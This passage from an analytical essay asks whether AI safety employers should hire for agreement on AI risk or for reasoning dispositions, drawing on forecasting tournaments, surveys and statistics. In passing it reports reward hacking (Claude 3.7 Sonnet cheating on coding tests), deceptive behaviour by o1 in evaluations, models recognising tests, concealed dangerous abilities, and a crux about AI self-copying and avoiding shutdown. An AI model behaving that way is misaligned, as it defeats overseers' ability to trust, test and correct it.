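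One participant described a senior professional with no AI safety experience who was hired to work with outside institutions and learned enough within weeks to have a large impact. This single success shows that a newcomer can learn the subject, but not that someone who doubts AI risk would set good strategy. The interviewers also suspect that some hiring managers mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of alignment with the organisation. Managers who make this mistake would deny promotion to people who agree with the organisation but don't yet talk like its staff.

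### Commercial pressure

At a company that sells AI, an evaluator whose correct safety finding delays a launch may reduce the value of everyone's shares, including their own. People who believe the danger is real have much more reason to accept that loss than people who think it is imaginary. Nonprofits face a milder version of the problem. The organisations that BlueDot spoke to have fewer than 50 staff and cannot match the salaries of large technology companies, so they want staff with motivation beyond pay.

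The writer on animal advocacy claims that value-aligned staff tend to accept lower pay and to stay when funding dips or the movement's reputation suffers. The writer also claims that they are often more willing to challenge bad decisions, because they see the mission as a constraint on their own conduct. The writer calls some of this an empirical tendency but gives no data. The same post describes organisations that use "mission as alibi", where staff have to put up with bad management because the cause matters more. The writer thinks hiring for shared values counteracts this problem, but it could also make the problem worse, since the people who care most about a cause have the most reason to endure a bad manager for its sake.

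Fear of AI does not reliably make people resist a launch, either. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and that a careless rival is six months behind, may conclude that their own company must release its model to fund staying ahead, an excuse that a colleague who doubts the danger would not have. C, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, would still leave for double the salary. Defenders of the requirement can answer that a believer has something to weigh against the money, but so does anyone who is serious about safety. A company worried about commercial pressure would learn more from asking candidates what they have given up in the past than from asking how likely they think a catastrophe is.

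### Five roles compared

How much these arguments justify depends on the job.

| Role | Can a manager check the work? | Main argument for agreement | What an employer could reasonably ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Partly | Sincerity in public | Belief in the position they will argue |
| Research lead | Seldom | Unsupervised choice of projects | Shared aims, and either a similar estimate or proof that they can choose projects as if they held one |
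| Evaluator | Partly | Commercial pressure; persistence in looking for danger | Seriousness about safety and willingness to report unwelcome results |
| Engineer | Mostly | Shared premises in a small team | Willingness to work from the team's premises |
| Accountant | Yes | Later promotion | Interest in the mission, at most |

Evaluators are the hardest case, because their beliefs about risk affect when they stop looking. Suppose two evaluators test whether a model is concealing a dangerous ability. Before the tests, one puts the chance at 30% and the other at 2%. The tests would expose such an ability 80% of the time, but they find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the first evaluator should now put the chance at about 8% and the second at about 0.4%. The first may well want another week of tests, while the second may sign the report. An employer who fears missing a danger more than delaying a launch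 would prefer the first evaluator.

But the same belief might lead that evaluator to read an ambiguous result as proof of danger. A protocol that fixes the number and type of tests in advance would reduce both problems without anyone having to agree about AI risk. It can't remove them, because a model might do something strange that the protocol's author didn't foresee, and someone then has to decide whether to investigate.

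Agreement matters less for engineers, because colleagues can review and run their code. On a team of five, though, an engineer may also decide what to build, so the argument about research leads applies. An employer may worry that an engineer will learn to train large models at a safety nonprofit and then take those skills to a company racing to build more powerful models. Requiring agreement does little to prevent this, because an engineer who fears AI may join such a company to make it safer.

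Even supporters of hiring for mission alignment ask for little of it in an accountant. The writer on animal advocacy would count it as a plus when two candidates are equally capable, partly because charities often cannot pay market rates. In the interviews on generalists, the participant with the most direct hiring experience said nonprofit experience was the best signal for operations roles, since nonprofits have their own compliance duties and funding cycles. Most employers in those interviews relied on a practical work test for such roles, which someone who doubts AI risk can pass.

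### The legal position

In Britain, an employer who rejects B for a low estimate could face a discrimination claim. The *Equality Act 2010* covers religious and philosophical belief and the lack of a belief, so it might protect doubters as well as believers. According to the government's explanatory notes to the Act, a philosophical belief must be genuine, cogent and serious, concern a weighty aspect of human life, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society. It must also be more than an opinion based on the information currently available, and B's 2% looks like such an opinion. A moral conviction is more likely to qualify. Brightmine's *Grainger plc and others v Nicholson* records that in 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a belief in coming climate catastrophe, together with a moral duty to act against it, could qualify. Even when a belief is protected, the Act lets an employer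 insist on it if the work makes it an occupational requirement and insisting is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A campaign group could argue this more easily for a spokesperson than for an accountant. US federal law protects religion rather than philosophical belief. The 2008 manual of the EEOC, the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination, counted moral beliefs held with the strength of religious ones as religious, but not social, political or economic philosophies. There appears to be no reported case about beliefs on AI risk. *The AI Conscientious Objector*, a blog post by the British HR firm Cintra, states that no employment tribunal has ruled even on whether opposition to AI is a protected belief.

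## Why would an organisation select on dispositions instead?

An employer can accept that beliefs affect people's work and still decide not to select for them. Agreement may be weak evidence of how well a candidate thinks. Colleagues who agree may make the same mistakes, and new evidence may overturn the view an employer hires for within a few years.

### Agreement as a sign of good judgement

Some employers may ask about AI risk to test judgement, on the theory that anyone who has thought hard about the subject will be worried. This test is useful only to the extent that good reasoners agree with the employer more often than other applicants do.

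Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 30 of them reason well. Suppose also that 60% of the good reasoners agree with the employer about AI risk, compared with 40% of the other applicants. Then 18 good reasoners and 28 others agree, so about 39% of the 46 who agree reason well. An employer who picks at random from those 46 raises the chance of hiring a good reasoner from 30% to 39%, but turns away 12 of the 30 good reasoners.

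Applicants can often work out the wanted answer from the advert. If all 100 learn to give it, everyone passes and the chance falls back to 30%. It can fall further if people who reason well are also more candid. Suppose the 12 good reasoners who disagree admit it, while the 42 others who disagree pretend. Then 88 people pass, 18 of them reason well, and the chance is about 20%. The employer would do better to draw names from a hat. (How often applicants really rehearse their answers, and whether interviewers notice, are separate questions.)

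The percentages in this example are invented, and the argument would fail if the real percentages were far enough apart. A hospital learns a lot when a doctor denies that germs cause disease, because hardly any competent doctor does. But well-informed people differ widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so requiring an estimate of at least 10% or 30% probably does a poor job of separating good reasoners from the rest. The weaker belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic is a more useful test, since few careful people would put the chance at exactly zero. An employer could reasonably treat an answer of zero as a warning sign while ignoring the difference between 2% and 30%.

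A disposition screen is not necessarily better. To beat a screen for agreement in this example, it would have to pass good reasoners more than 1.5 times as often as other people, and applicants can rehearse sounding humble as easily as sounding alarmed. Its main advantage is that the interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Candidate A's 30% looked the same as C's until the interviewer asked for reasons.

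The Bayes argument also does not apply to an employer who wants agreement for its own sake, such as a campaign group that needs a sincere spokesperson.

### Colleagues who make the same mistakes

Suppose a director asks ten staff members to estimate how likely it is that a new model is hiding a dangerous ability, and averages their answers. If their errors are independent, the high guesses tend to cancel the low ones, but averaging won't remove an error that comes from a mistaken premise they all share.

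Statisticians can put a number on the difference. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error, a measure of how widely that person's judgements scatter around the truth. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two people, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average of *n* judgements is then

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

The formula comes from adding *n* individual variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by *n*². For ten people, the variance of the average is 0.10σ² with no correlation and 0.55σ² with a correlation of 0.5. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so averaging cuts it by about two thirds in the first case and about a quarter in the second. Hiring more people with the same correlation barely helps, because the variance can never fall below ρσ². With a hundred people, it would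 still be 0.505σ².

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, expressed the information lost to correlation as the number of independent sources that would be equally informative. For *n* experts with equal pairwise correlation ρ, that number is *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], so ten people with a correlation of 0.5 are as informative as about 1.8 independent ones.

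Real experts tend to agree with one another. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. An employer can't put these figures straight into the formula, because they are correlations between forecasts, not between errors, and forecasters can agree simply because they are all accurate.

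Broomell and Budescu also report a 1978 formula by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, which avoids this problem by using correlations between forecasts. If *v* is the average correlation between one person's forecasts and the actual outcomes, and *r* is the average correlation between two people's forecasts, the correlation between the group's average forecast and the outcomes is *v*√*n*/√[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. For ten strong forecasters from one school of thought, with *v* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.6, this correlation would be 0.625. For ten weaker forecasters whose forecasts differ more, with *v* at 0.4 and *r* at 0.3, it would be about 0.66.

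*When is a crowd wise?* (2014) makes a similar point about adding one person to a group. In its mathematical model, the best addition is someone as different as possible from the existing members, even if that person is less skilled. By that reasoning, a team of people like C might gain more from hiring B than from hiring another person like C.

The same paper also finds that a crowd usually still beats a single judge when its members are biased and correlated, which limits the argument. A like-minded team therefore performs like a smaller team of independent thinkers, but it is usually better than one person. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives an exception, in which two people's errors have variances of 2 and 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, their average has a variance of 0.75, which is better than either person alone. If the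 errors have a covariance of 1 (a correlation of about 0.7), the variance rises to 1.25, and the group would do better to ask only the more accurate person.

Hiring on dispositions would not necessarily make employees' errors independent. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the most important source of agreement between experts is how strongly the pieces of information they use are correlated, and experts often share training and data as well. Ten careful people who took the same course and read the same forum could make the same mistakes as easily as ten people screened for agreement about AI risk. An employer who wants independent errors would also have to recruit from different fields.

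MIRI could reply that it doesn't need a variety of views among its own staff, because a government can listen both to an organisation that assumes a halt is necessary and to one that assumes it is not. This works as long as organisations screen for different beliefs. If most of them recruit from one network and ask for the same conclusion, a government that listens to many of them will learn little more than it would from one.

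### How a company can come to share a convenient belief

The variance formula assumes that people's errors average out to zero. Hiring can break that assumption by selecting people who are all wrong in the same direction.

Vojta Kovarik, in the forum post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, imagines an AI company choosing between a 10% chance of destroying the world and a certain loss of 20% of its market share. Applicants' guesses about the danger vary, so if the company hires only people who think the danger is low enough to accept, all its employees will sincerely believe that the risky option is better. Kovarik expects such things to happen mostly without anyone planning them, and adds in the comments that a preference for one belief could be hidden inside something else, such as "culture fit".

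Suppose the true risk is 10%, and ten applicants estimate it at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24%. Their average is exactly right. A company that hires only people who say 5% or less gets the first three, whose average is 2.3%. Each of them will find that two intelligent colleagues reached a similar estimate, and may take this as confirmation even though the hiring rule produced the agreement.

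A safety nonprofit that requires an estimate of at least 10% has the same problem in reverse. It hires the last five, whose average is about 16%. Its staff would also be sincere and would also take their colleagues' agreement as confirmation. An employer who ignored the estimates and hired the best reasoners would avoid this bias, unless the interviewers found explanations for estimates near their own more convincing.

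The post is a thought experiment, with some testimony in the comments. One commenter, who works at OpenAI, calls selective hiring "very real" and says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, while many who care a great deal leave because of stress. The commenter guesses that the vast majority of the company's staff don't regard extinction from AI as a serious prospect. This is one employee's impression, and it gives a larger role to people's own choices than to interviews, which can't select worried people who never apply.

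Theory suggests that the two routes work together. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, uses an economic model to show how shared beliefs can arise, often unintentionally, from whom a firm selects, who chooses to join it, and what staff learn together under a manager's direction. He also warns that strong culture and good performance may appear linked because success makes a company like-minded. If so, the success of like-minded companies is poor evidence that hiring for agreement works.

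Another commenter on Kovarik's post offers a less worrying reading, that AI company staff may accept that their company's work is dangerous but think its bankruptcy would hand power to a more careless rival. The commenter thinks this reasoning can be sensible, but worries that people at so many companies believe theirs is the better one. They can't all be right, and selective hiring is one explanation for why so many believe it.

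The explanation is also too easy to use. As commenters on the post point out, someone who finds no bias in a company's hiring criteria can always claim that the bias must operate less directly. An employer could test for it by comparing the estimates of applicants, recent hires and people who left. If all three groups gave similar figures, selective hiring would be a poor explanation of the staff's beliefs.

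### When the evidence changes

A person hired this year may still work for the organisation in five years, and evidence about AI can change a good deal within a year. In 2022, Jan Leike, then a leader of alignment research at OpenAI, wrote that he was optimistic about preventing misalignment, though he was unsure how the technology would develop. Developers then made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. In one threat model, this training turns models into agents that pursue harmful goals of their own and deceive people to protect those goals.

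Some early results fitted that account. Leike lists several in *Alignment is not solved*, which he wrote at Anthropic after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o1 often behaved deceptively in evaluations. He nevertheless concluded that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", a view he had already leaned towards and now held more confidently. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved."

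Others read similar evidence differently. A commenter on the forum post *It’s really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* was surprised that anyone had become more hopeful. Over the previous year, the commenter had concluded that misalignment was at least as hard a problem as they had thought, partly because models were getting better at recognising when they were being tested. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that little evidence had emerged to rule out alignment being about as hard as the Apollo Moon programme.

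If an employer had made belief in the reinforcement-learning threat model a condition of employment in 2022, it would have had to decide a few years later whether someone with Leike's view still met it. Candidate A would also have difficulty, because A's estimate depends on what prominent researchers think, and A has no way of choosing between them when they disagree. B and C could each go back to their reasons and check which ones the new results affected.

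Agreeing on the day of the interview doesn't make anyone stubborn. C would pass the agreement screen and would still change the estimate when the evidence changed. But C would then have a reason to keep quiet, knowing that the organisation hires for the old estimate. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse how people can end up enforcing norms that conflict with their own beliefs, so that an organisation's norms drift away from what its members think. A team could keep rewarding people for professing a threat model that most of its members had privately dropped.

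People can also update too much, since most single findings deserve only a small change of mind. A result that is 1.2 times as likely if a threat model is right as if it is wrong should raise someone's confidence in that model from 30% to about 34%. A researcher who moved to 60% after one alarming test and down to 10% after one reassuring one might abandon a good two-year project twice, and would be a worse hire than a stubborn colleague.

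### What good habits leave out

An employer who selects only for calibration and openness could build a team that is excellent at forecasting dangers but doesn't much care to prevent them. A professional gambler may be very well calibrated and have no interest in whether AI hurts anyone. The OpenAI commenter guesses that many senior people there are no longer driven by money but by the wish to achieve something great in machine learning, a liking for writing code, or the chance to help shape the future. Some of them would probably do well on any test of open-mindedness.

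This is why seriousness about safety belongs among the dispositions, but adding it shrinks the pool of candidates. If 30 of 100 applicants reason well and 40% of those are serious about safety, only 12 are left before the employer has looked at anyone's skills. Interviewers may also mistake a low estimate of AI risk, like B's, for a lack of seriousness.

Openness can also slow a team down. Someone can always propose one more test or one more reading of the opposing case, and colleagues who pride themselves on being open-minded may find it awkward to refuse. But people can be open to evidence without waiting for all of it. Suppose a team is 70% confident that the first of two monitoring designs is better. A month-long test has a 60% chance of raising that confidence to 80% and a 40% chance of lowering it to 55%. The team would choose the first design either way, so the test can't help with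 this decision. If a bad result would lower their confidence to 40%, the test could be worth running. An interviewer could give candidates a case like this and see whether they ask what the test might change.

The lack of a shared plan is harder to fix. Ten people can reason well and still arrive with ten defensible ideas about what matters most, and interview questions about calibration won't help the director choose which to fund. In the theoretical model in *Culture Clash* (Van den Steen, 2010), shared beliefs lead managers to delegate more and monitor less. Staff also put more effort into carrying out decisions, and coordination is faster. These benefits matter most when nobody can write down in advance what employees should do. *Set in Stone*, a paper on corporate culture, gives the example of a firm hit by the COVID-19 pandemic. A safety team that discovers something alarming on a Friday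 night might be in a similar position.

But in the same model, organisations with shared beliefs experiment less and collect less information. A group that campaigns for a policy may find this drawback worth accepting, since it has already decided what to ask for. The drawback is much more serious for METR, whose work consists of running experiments and collecting information.

In a team with mixed beliefs, people who doubt the director's plan can still follow it, and they will do so more willingly if the director writes down which results would end it.

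## Can a person be serious about AI safety and doubt the main threat models?

An employer who screens for seriousness wants people who treat a possible harm as a reason to act carefully. Whether a sceptic can qualify depends on how likely a harm must be to justify care, and simple arithmetic is enough to work this out for any particular precaution.

### How likely a harm must be to justify a precaution

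Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that may contain a dangerous fault. Let *p* be the probability that the fault causes a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the fraction of the expected loss that the precaution would remove. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the company pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

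*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*.

Subtracting *p*(1 − *e*)*L* from both sides leaves *C* < *peL*, so the company should take the precaution when

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and an extra week of testing would cost $20 million and halve the expected loss. The testing is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.4% ($20 million divided by $5 billion). One manager, Ines, puts the chance at 1%, and another, Tom, puts it at 20%. The testing saves $50 million on average by Ines's estimate and $1 billion by Tom's. Both figures exceed the cost, so both managers agree to test, although Tom thinks a disaster is twenty times as likely as Ines does.

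They may still disagree about how long to test. If each week costs $20 million and halves the remaining expected loss, testing reduces Ines's expected loss by $50 million in the first week, $25 million in the second and $12.5 million in the third, so she stops after two weeks. Tom's weekly reduction doesn't fall below $20 million until the seventh week, so he stops after six. His probability is twenty times as high as Ines's, but he wants only three times as much testing.

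Tom and Ines make opposite decisions when the precaution is expensive. Suppose the only way to halve the expected loss is to scrap the model and train a new one for $500 million. The threshold rises to 10%, so Tom scraps the model and Ines releases it, though both have applied the same rule to the same costs.

People who give the same probability can also disagree, because *C* and *e* are estimates too. The cost of delay includes whatever good the model would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes possible benefits of rapid progress, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Someone who expects that much from AI could share Tom's 20% and still refuse to scrap the model. As for *e*, Hadshar, writing with the same institute about its forecasts of AI risk, points out that if the risk is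 completely intractable, it doesn't matter whether it is high or low. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and thinks nothing can reduce it has no more reason to take precautions than someone who puts it at zero.

The rule gives strange results when the possible loss is human extinction. If each of eight billion lives is worth $1 million, the loss is $8 quadrillion, and a $20 million precaution that removed only 1% of it would be worth taking even if the probability of extinction were one in four million. Almost anyone who admits that extinction is possible would put the probability higher than that, so the rule would seem to require nearly everyone to support nearly any precaution that might help a little.

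A sceptic can fairly answer that nobody can tell a probability of one in four million from one in four billion. People's estimates of such small chances depend heavily on how the question is worded. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out the institute's finding that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it would be smaller among experts and practised forecasters. An interviewer who compared a candidate's tiny probability with a tiny threshold could change the result by asking for odds instead of a percentage.

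### The belief that seriousness requires

Screening for seriousness about a danger does screen for some agreement, then, because a serious person has to believe that the danger is likely enough, and preventable enough, to justify at least one precaution. How much agreement it requires depends on the precaution the interviewer has in mind. If interviewers ask whether a candidate would pay for another week of tests, Ines passes, along with anyone else whose estimate is above 0.4%. If they treat refusing to scrap the model as a lack of seriousness, they reject everyone whose estimate is below 10%, just as an explicit 10% minimum would. They may not notice they are doing this, because nobody mentioned a probability.

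An interviewer can avoid this by giving candidates the costs and asking what they would do given their own estimate of the risk. Ines could then show that she would test for two weeks, and that she would scrap the model if replacing it cost $40 million instead of $500 million. A candidate who estimates the risk at 1% and would refuse even the first week of tests either rejects the figures or cares little about the loss, and the interviewer can ask which.

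Many AI researchers seem to think catastrophic risks from AI deserve concern without accepting stronger claims about them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 120%.

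Respondents could agree that researchers should be concerned without giving anything up, though, and Field did not ask what they would be willing to give up. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. He notes that experts who already cared about safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less likely.

### The 2022 tournament

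If careful people who examined the arguments reached similar estimates of AI risk, an employer could treat a very different estimate as a sign of poor reasoning, and screening for agreement would largely screen for good reasoning habits too. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether such people reach similar estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biological risk. The others were *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. They could also win prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

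Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. Under this method, participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more for coming close. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, as Hadshar reports them, along with those of the fifth of each group that best predicted other people's answers.

| Group | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people |
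|---|---|---|
| AI experts (30 and 29 people) | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts best at predicting others (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters best at predicting others (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

Candidate B's 2% would have been close to the median superforecaster's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. An employer who required an estimate of at least 10% would have rejected the median superforecaster and hired the median AI expert.

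The groups disagreed about more than when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

But the two groups would have spent money in similar ways. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, and how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share in each case. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one caused by AI, perhaps because they thought work on AI had less funding. The groups' first choices differed only when the institute asked them, at the end of the tournament, to divide $50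 billion as if nobody were spending anything on catastrophic risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second, while the experts still put AI first. Like Ines and Tom, the two groups agreed on what to do next and disagreed about how much to do in total.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when nobody is likely to prove them wrong soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated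 how worried other people were.

There are also more ordinary explanations. Several participants who commented on the institute's announcement blamed the format. One recalled being on a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%), which left fewer of them to persuade others or be persuaded.

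The experts were also an unusual sample. According to a passage of the institute's report that another commenter quoted, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement for doing as much good as possible, and worry about AI is common among its members. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from whom the institute recruited, and the experts' 12% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed.

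### Did the more accurate forecasters worry more?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of forecasters did not consistently give higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

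This counts against using an estimate of risk as a test of judgement. An employer would have gained no accuracy on these questions by hiring only worried people or only sceptics. The people in the table who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of risk, but that does not outweigh this evidence. Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

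On AI alone, the experts, who worried more, forecast better than the superforecasters. The institute looked at three scores on tests of language models and the gold-level performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given these results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

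Someone who wants to hire worried people could cite these results, since people who underestimate how fast AI improves may therefore underestimate its dangers. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and climate experts overestimated progress in carbon capture. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts better for AI but worse for carbon capture. Four questions about AI are too few to show whether the AI experts had better judgement or just expected fast progress in years when it happened.

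Individually, participants also failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This also limits what the scores can show about catastrophes, since a person who thinks disaster very unlikely and a person who gives it a 10% chance by 2100 could make almost identical forecasts for 2024.

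### Eight weeks of argument

The institute tried again with fewer people and more time. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them work together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The organisers found the worried participants, all experts, through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

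The participants read background material, exchanged arguments online and talked on video calls. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, fewer than a million people remained for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried participants' fell from 25% to 20%.

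Even the fall from 25% to 20% may have had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. The organisers had also chosen people for their strong views, and extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people answer the same question again.

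The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the median worried participant, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Laziness and ignorance are therefore poor explanations for the sceptics' figure. The sceptics had done much of what a serious doubter would do, and several described themselves as concerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. That is true of cheap precautions, but not of ones as expensive as scrapping the model in the example with Ines and Tom.

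The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions about the near future whose answers would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities such as copying themselves without help and avoiding shutdown. If such a group found them, the sceptics would worry more, and if it did not, the others would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that for a typical pair, one from each side, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

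One of their made-up examples shows why the gap would stay so wide. A sceptic whose estimate is 1% might have a 20% chance of seeing some alarming result by 2030, and would go up to 3.37% if it came and down to 0.41% if it didn't. That sceptic is open to evidence, since the alarming result would more than triple the estimate, but an employer who required 10% would still reject them even after that result.

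Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to forecast.

This difference could bias a disposition screen. An interviewer looking for the openness that Open Philanthropy asks of its staff might mistake a sceptic's distrust of long arguments for a closed mind. Such distrust can be sensible, because an argument with five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, has only about a 33% chance of being right at every step. An interviewer who valued only a record of accurate short-term forecasts might make the opposite mistake and underrate a candidate who reasons carefully from theory.

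The two sides disagreed much less about the longer term. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried side). The sceptics put the chance of some severe outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the worried side at 40%. An employer would therefore find a large gap between them on the risk of an existential catastrophe this century, but fairly close answers on the risk of any severe harm over the next thousand years.

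The project shows that intelligent people can study the arguments for weeks, understand them, and still give estimates more than a hundredfold apart. Some of them must be badly wrong, but an interviewer is unlikely to find out which in an hour. The project had only 22 participants, all picked because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how often ordinary candidates would converge.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

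The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period before 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. In the slow case, AI would be a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it would match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

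An employer who required an estimate of at least 10% would therefore accept or reject this median expert depending on how fast the question assumed AI would improve. Combining the 2% and the 10% into one estimate would require the panel's estimate of the chance of rapid progress, which it has not clearly given. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an earlier figure often read as that chance came from a different question, which asked what percentage of panel members in 2030 would say that progress had been rapid.

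The panel also provides some evidence that people's views move closer together as events unfold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, in mid-2025 and nine months later. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. But the question was about how much AI would change the world, and someone who expects enormous change may expect it to be good.

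People who lead work on existential risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication of their answers, the median was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody gave less than 5%. A critic objected that the guest list favoured people with a particular set of views, and an organiser accepted that this was fair for an event about existential risk. The absence of anyone like candidate B could mean that people who study the subject deeply end up worried, or that people who aren't worried seldom become leaders in the field or receive invitations.

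Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. He found that 63% of his respondents had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some of that correlation may also arise because worried people read more about safety. When Field had respondents read a short passage, in some cases about the dangers of AI, their views barely changed.

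Among respondents who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. An employer would have reason to ask whether a sceptical candidate knows the idea, but some who know it will probably still be sceptical.

Some of these sceptics may worry about other dangers from AI. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that before the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A candidate who thinks a deceptive AI is far-fetched but expects AI to crash a power grid is serious about safety. But that seriousness may not help much on a team that tests whether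 models hide their abilities, because such tests do little to prevent a crash. So the team's manager would have to ask what the candidate thinks of the danger the job is meant to reduce.

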